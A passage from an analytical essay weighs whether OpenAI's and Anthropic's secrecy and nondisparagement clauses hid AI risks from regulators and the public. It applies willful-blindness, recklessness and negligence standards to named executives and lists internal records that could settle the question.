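Regulators didn't write the contracts, so the only possible charge here is that the companies hid something from them. OpenAI's release made an exception for government agencies, but it was unclear whether this covered concerns that staff volunteered, and the release also made staff waive compensation. Both terms could have discouraged reports, as the whistleblowers who complained to the SEC alleged.

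The exception is only weak evidence that OpenAI had nothing to hide. American law already limited a company's power to stop reports to agencies, and a lawyer would normally include an exception to keep the rest of the contract enforceable. The exceptions in Nanda's agreement are weak evidence too, because British law overrides contract terms that block protected whistleblowing. But neither company is known to have invoked its clause against someone who went to the authorities. The evidence suggests that OpenAI put an obstacle in the way of some reports, but it doesn't establish why. Anthropic's obstacle seems smaller in the one agreement whose terms are partly public, though its American agreements might be different.

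#### The public

The argument that the companies were hiding information is strongest for these agreements. OpenAI barred former staff from criticising it, even truthfully, and from revealing the agreements' terms. Its clause refers to the company's reputation, which shows that protecting it was one purpose. At Anthropic, Nanda couldn't even disclose that his agreement existed, but far fewer people probably signed such agreements there, and refusing would have cost them only a severance payment.

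But hiding criticism is different from hiding a known danger. A company may want to silence a former employee who is wrong, or who merely dislikes her old boss. Showing that OpenAI used the nondisparagement clause to hide dangers would require evidence that its leaders had particular dangers in mind when they adopted or kept it. The disclosures since 2024 don't include such evidence. Confidentiality agreements also kept more facts hidden than the nondisparagement clause did.

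The best evidence that Anthropic did not intend the clauses to hide dangers is that similar ones appear in standard severance templates. The best evidence that it did is the allegation that the company once refused to remove a clause when a departing employee asked. Even if the allegation is true, the company might have feared a complaint about a dismissal rather than a warning about its models.

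The public was not willfully blind either, because most people had no reason to suspect that these contracts existed, and the secrecy clauses made them hard to discover.

### Signing papers without reading them

Whether the companies avoided learning about AI risks is a separate question from whether OpenAI's executives avoided learning what was in their own contracts. If Altman signed the Aestas agreement in April 2023 without reading it, how bad that was depends on what he suspected at the time.

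He was willfully blind under Global-Tech only if he thought the agreement very probably contained something like the threat to vested equity and took deliberate steps not to find out. Leaving the pages unread would probably not be enough, because the Supreme Court required active efforts to avoid knowing. Some lower courts are less strict. Simons describes rulings from the federal appeals court in Chicago that accept "purely psychological avoidance", in which a person cuts off his normal curiosity by an effort of will. Simons finds it troubling that a jury could infer this from a failure to ask questions, and a later judge on the same court was also sceptical.

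Altman was reckless if he knew there was a substantial risk that the agreement treated departing staff unfairly and signed it anyway without a good reason. He was negligent if he didn't recognize that risk but should have. His admission that he should have known comes close to the Supreme Court's description of negligence. It is better evidence that he was at least negligent than that he was only negligent, because people rarely admit to the worst thing they have done.

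He may also have acted reasonably when he signed. If a chief executive signs 500 documents a year averaging 40 pages each, reading them all at two minutes a page would take about 670 hours, a third of a working year. Relying on lawyers to point out unusual terms is a sensible way to meet Sarch's duty to inform oneself, unless the lawyers do point something out or the executive has let them know that he doesn't want to hear about problems.

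The excuse is weaker for Kwon and Lightcap. Both men's signatures appear on exit papers, and if they signed such papers regularly, each departure gave them another chance to read the form. Sarch argues, in *Beyond Willful Ignorance* and elsewhere, that repeated reckless ignorance can sometimes substitute for knowledge even though it isn't willful. That might apply to an executive who had some idea that the form was harsh and kept signing it, but not to one who had no reason to worry and whose signature an assistant added automatically.

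Willful blindness also becomes irrelevant once somebody knows about the problem. Kwon wrote that the team had caught it about a month before the story broke. The set of papers dated 29 April suggests that OpenAI may have sent out the same terms after that. If it did, the people responsible knew about at least part of the problem when they acted.

It isn't publicly known who signed severance agreements on Anthropic's behalf, so the closest comparison is with McCandlish's statement that some agreements were "unclear" about secrecy. Habryka had just alleged publicly that Anthropic had required at least one person to keep an agreement secret. If McCandlish answered without checking the agreements, he knew he might be wrong, which is closer to recklessness than to an innocent mistake. If he had checked them and found Nanda's, he knew his statement was misleading. He might also have relied on a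 colleague's summary that left out the explicit agreements, in which case the fault was more likely carelessness. None of these is quite willful blindness unless he deliberately avoided looking.

### Records that could change the verdict

The public evidence indicates that the clauses hid criticism from the public, but it does not prove that either company used them to avoid learning about dangers. Internal records could quickly change this assessment. The table lists the most useful records and what different findings would suggest.

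| Record | What it might contain | What that would support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts of OpenAI's exit papers from 2019 | A request to keep safety complaints out of the press | Hiding known problems |
| The same drafts | A form copied from another company without discussion | Carelessness about the gag clauses |
| Lawyers' emails about the Aestas agreement | A clear warning to Altman about vested equity | He knew about the threat |
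| The same emails | An instruction from Altman not to explain the terms on departing staff | Willful blindness, if he already suspected a problem |
| Notes from exit interviews | Detailed safety concerns that reached executives | Hiding, because the executives knew |
| Instructions to the interviewers | An order not to ask about safety or not to write the answers down | Avoidance or deniability |
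| Messages between executives and former staff | A threat to use the exit papers against someone who contacted a director | Keeping the board ignorant |
| Anthropic's severance negotiations | A refusal to drop the clause for someone who had raised a safety concern | Hiding, and possibly a wish to avoid outside scrutiny |

A missing record would be harder to interpret. If OpenAI had no notes of what departing safety researchers said, its executives might have avoided creating them, or nobody at such a fast-growing company might have thought to take them. An email in which an executive rejected a proposal to keep notes would be much stronger evidence of avoidance.

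The lawyers' emails would probably be the best evidence about Altman, but they are among the least likely to become public. American law generally lets a company keep confidential legal advice out of court, although the company may lose that protection if the advice helped it commit a crime or fraud. A company can also choose to disclose the advice, so OpenAI could release what its lawyers told Altman about the 2023 agreement if that would support his account.
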